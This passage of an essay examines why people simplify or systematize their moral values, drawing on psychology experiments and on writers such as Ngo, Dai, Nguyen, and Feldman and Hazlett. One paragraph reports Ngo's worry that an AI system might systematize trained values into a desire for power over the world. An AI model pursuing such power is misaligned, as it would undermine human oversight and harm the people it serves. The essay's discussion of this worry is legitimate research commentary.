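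Ngo replied that people's original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone may think it right to pull a lever to divert a trolley and wrong to push a man in front of it, but also believe that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. Their rules give conflicting answers, and systematizing their values would give them a procedure for choosing between those rules, which they now lack.

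This explains why they might want to settle the conflict, but they could also settle it by adding an exception. Another commenter compared moral experience to learning chess. Beginners learn a fixed value for each piece, and as they become experts they learn that a piece's value depends on the others around it, so their rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions. If moral judgement develops in the same way, experience may make people's values more complicated. The comparison has a weakness, because chess players can judge an exception by whether it helps them win, and people who disagree about ethics may have no such test.

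Ngo developed the idea to predict what advanced AI systems might come to value. He worries, for example, that a system whose training made it value curiosity and access to more tools might systematize these into a desire for power over the world. But he also expects early systems with human-level abilities to be more conservative than people, because they can store more and so have less need to simplify. Tests of existing language models have mostly measured consistency. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models' choices between pairs of outcomes contained fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. Critics object that such answers can depend on how researchers word the question and whether they let the model decline to choose. Even if the results are reliable, they do not show systematization, because a utility function can give each outcome an unrelated number.

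### Other reasons why people might simplify

One of Dai's readers thought that people keep their old, complicated motives and only profess a simple theory of what they value, because it helps them win arguments and find allies. This would explain why so few people follow their theory to its extreme conclusions. Dai replied that adopting a theory does shift people's intuitions and actions towards it, and the reader agreed but thought the shift was small. Dai also pointed out that failing to live by a theory doesn't prove that someone is insincere, since people who sincerely want to lose weight also overeat.

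Simplifying may also be a habit that some people learn from their culture. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people in twelve groups stories about acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but harmed nobody. In one, a man had sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, tolerated this. They often appealed to the principle that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why such acts were wrong, many paused or stared at him in disbelief, as if the question needed no answer.

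Ngo suggests that many people in Western countries have systematized their morality around harm, citing their tolerance of harmless but disgusting acts. But the students were as likely as anyone else to say that the acts bothered them, so if Dai's shortcut was at work, it had changed their moral judgments but not their feelings. Haidt also compared different groups instead of following the same people over time, so the students may have learned the harm principle from their parents or teachers and never had a more complicated morality to simplify.

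Simple values may also be easier to use. Zhao doubted this, but Ngo thinks utilitarians can avoid most of the difficulty of applying their theory by following habits that usually do the most good, much as Mill advised. People with many separate rules may have to argue about how each applies to every new situation, as religious scholars often do. So a simple theory might save effort in the long run, mainly for people who often face unfamiliar cases.

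Institutions can also simplify people's values for them. *Value Capture* describes a holiday in Europe that a relative of Nguyen's took with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. They got a clear daily score for steps but none for friendship.

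Nguyen calls it value capture when someone with rich or still unformed values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. Using a number as a rough guide doesn't count. For example, someone who wants to feel healthier may aim for 10,000 steps a day, then ask after a few months whether they feel healthier and change the target if they don't.

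His main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before that, applicants often had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law and others in serving poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Some were responding to employers, who also cared about the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder concluded from online discussions that a majority cared about rank itself.

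Nguyen grants that value capture has attractions, because it makes people's values clear, coherent and easy to explain. But this simplification differs from the one Ngo describes, because the metric replaces the old values instead of including them as special cases. A utilitarian can say why honesty and kindness used to seem important, but someone who now values a higher step count can't use that goal to explain what was good about going to the opera. The metric replaces the old values because an institution can easily measure and compare it, which has little to do with whether it fits most of what the person cared about.

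### Whether experiments show simplification

These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at people who already have simple values, so it would help to watch people's values change. Psychologists have done this in several experiments. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to imagine they were looking for a job and to rate features such as a private office, a cubicle or a long commute. Later, the students chose between Splendor, a company that offered a short commute and a private office, and Bonnie's Best, which offered a higher salary and more holiday. The researchers told half of the students that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial area, and told the other half the opposite. When Splendor had the better location, 92% chose it, and when Bonnie's Best did, 72% chose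 Bonnie's Best.

When the students rated the features again, they rated those of the job they had chosen higher, on average, and those of the job they had turned down lower. So a pleasant neighbourhood had changed how much they wanted a private office, although the two are unrelated. Chen and Risen's objection applies here too, since people's choices may reveal tastes that their first ratings missed. But the researchers decided at random which job had the better location, and location determined most of the choices, so the students' earlier tastes probably explain only part of the change.

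In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues left out the location and told another 80 students to delay their decision because one of the companies might be sold. Students who eventually chose Bonnie's Best shifted their ratings in its favour before they committed themselves. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores favoured Splendor, their average went from −0.07 to −0.22 while they waited and to −0.27 after they chose. Among those who chose Splendor, the average rose only from 0.06 to 0.11, which could be due to chance.

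These students' preferences became more coherent, because more of their ratings supported the same job. They also became simpler in one sense, since anyone who knew which job a student had chosen could predict the ratings better. But the students still cared about salary, holidays, commuting and office space, and had not found a broader value that explained why these things mattered.

The change also faded quickly. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the experiment with 28 students, whose ratings of the features had returned to their original level a week later. With 82 other students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes. This suggests that the shift was real while it lasted, because if the second ratings had only recorded the students' existing tastes more accurately, the later ratings should have matched them. One change may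 have lasted longer. The average importance students gave to the things their chosen job did badly on fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and had risen only to 4.75 a week later. With 28 students, though, it is hard to tell whether this means anything.

Changes to moral principles seem to last longer. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the principle that in matters of life and death, one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this, but most also think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. The researchers asked 195 people to judge several situations, and only some of them saw the transplant case, which came last. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the principle, which was mixed in with unrelated statements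 to hide the purpose of the study.

Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, those who had seen the transplant case had initially agreed less with the principle, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The difference was still about 0.6 when they returned. In a second experiment, 117 people completed both parts, and some of them did not rate the principle until the later session. About 67% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had not seen the transplant case would have rated the principle higher than a randomly chosen person who had seen it. People therefore seem to have changed their minds without being asked about the principle, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to look consistent.

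This is close to the opposite of what Dai described. The participants had a simple principle and an intuition that contradicted it, and they kept the intuition and trusted the principle less. Their views became more coherent but probably not simpler, since "save the most lives" now needed an exception or had to be weighed against other rules. The experiment doesn't refute Dai, because he described a pattern with a few outliers, and the participants had only one principle and one strong intuition. But it shows that people do not always give up a judgement about a particular case to keep a simple rule.

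Some participants may never have accepted the principle as a rule without exceptions. Lerner (2013) draws on research showing that people often agree with false universal statements, such as "all ducks lay eggs" (male ducks don't). Someone who agrees that we should always save the most lives may likewise mean only that we usually should. Horne and colleagues also allow that some people may not have thought of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". Seeing the transplant case would then have shown them what the principle implied without changing what they valued. This suggests another answer to Dai's puzzle. Some people who accept a moral system that doesn't fit their values may not have noticed the misfit, or may not take the system literally.

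### Whether the order of the cases matters

Dai's guess that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they meet theories has some indirect support. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers and other people to judge pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair contrasted pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people with diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one. The participants later said whether they accepted certain general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Many people use this doctrine to explain why pushing the man is worse.

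| | Philosophers who judged the two cases equally | Philosophers who accepted the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing first | 73% | 46% |
| Diverting first | 54% | 62% |

Many philosophers who first judged that pushing the man was wrong seem to have felt they had to judge diverting the trolley just as harshly. They then had less use for a principle that distinguished the two cases. Philosophers with doctorates in ethics were no more resistant to the effect of order. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reported that 75% of them judged the cases equally when pushing came first and 50% when diverting came first.

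In both orders, philosophers tended to endorse principles that matched the judgements they had just made. A preference for simplicity would have led both groups to drop the distinction, but the philosophers who saw the diverting case first were more likely to accept it. This is evidence that people seek coherence, and that the order of the questions affects whether their view ends up simpler or more complicated.

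The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman noted that people who were not philosophers had shown the opposite pattern, and that the order of some cases had also affected philosophers' views about principles with no obvious connection to those cases. They also tested whether careful thought would help, by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect of order, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions or said they already had a stable opinion. Other researchers have since confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

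None of these experiments directly tests whether people simplify their values. To test this, researchers could ask people about many cases, show some of the participants a principle that fits most of their answers, and question everyone again months later. If Dai is right, those who saw the principle should change the answers that didn't fit it and follow the principle in new cases. As of 2026, psychologists do not seem to have published such a test. For now, the best evidence that people simplify their values comes from the lives of utilitarians and others with simple moral theories, who are unusual people.

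### Leaving a conflict unresolved

People who neither simplify their values nor add exceptions may live with the conflict. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, argue that this is often reasonable. They describe someone deciding whether to have a child. She wants to care for a child and have a family, but she also wants to sleep through the night, travel freely and avoid adding to climate change. Feldman and Hazlett call her ambivalent because she has opposing desires and does not judge either option better.

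Feldman and Hazlett's argument starts from a difference between truth and goodness. A statement can't be both true and false, so nobody should believe both it and its opposite. But having a child can be good in some ways and bad in others. If it is appropriate to want whatever is good in some way, a person can appropriately both want a child and want not to have one. Someone who felt only one of these desires would be missing something. Feldman and Hazlett add that having both desires is still reasonable even if the two options only seem good to the person.

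Like the person who gets out of bed from a sense of duty, someone with conflicting desires can still have consistent preferences. The woman's case is different because she has no overall judgement, and Feldman and Hazlett give four situations in which this could be reasonable:

- The options may seem equally good.
- They may involve values that nobody can measure against each other.
- The question may be too complicated for her to answer.
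- Her choice may change what she values, as having a child often does.

If she finds the options equally good, she can satisfy all four axioms by being indifferent. In the other situations she may have a gap in her preferences, which violates completeness. But as in the example of the apple and the orange, she can still avoid losing out if she remembers what she has turned down.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that ambivalence may sometimes be sensible but is never desirable for its own sake. He admired wholehearted people, who have decided which of their conflicting desires they stand behind. Feldman and Hazlett reply that deciding this may not end the struggle. If the woman concludes that she really wants a child and dismisses her other desire as fear of the unknown, she may still feel that desire and come to see part of herself as alien. And if she gets rid of it, she may be betraying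 something she cared about, such as her independence.

She will still have to act, but she can do so without deciding which option is better. Feldman and Hazlett point out that someone who can't decide whether to eat an éclair may flip a coin and remain just as ambivalent afterwards. So although Ngo is right that people can't always work out what to do from conflicting values, they don't have to adopt simpler ones.

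Flipping a coin is less acceptable when other people need to predict a decision or work together on it. Nguyen suggests that people should hold different kinds of values at different scales. A single shared number is much more useful for cutting carbon emissions than for deciding which music to love, because cutting emissions requires millions of people to coordinate, and the benefit of coordinating can outweigh what each of them loses by not choosing their own measure.
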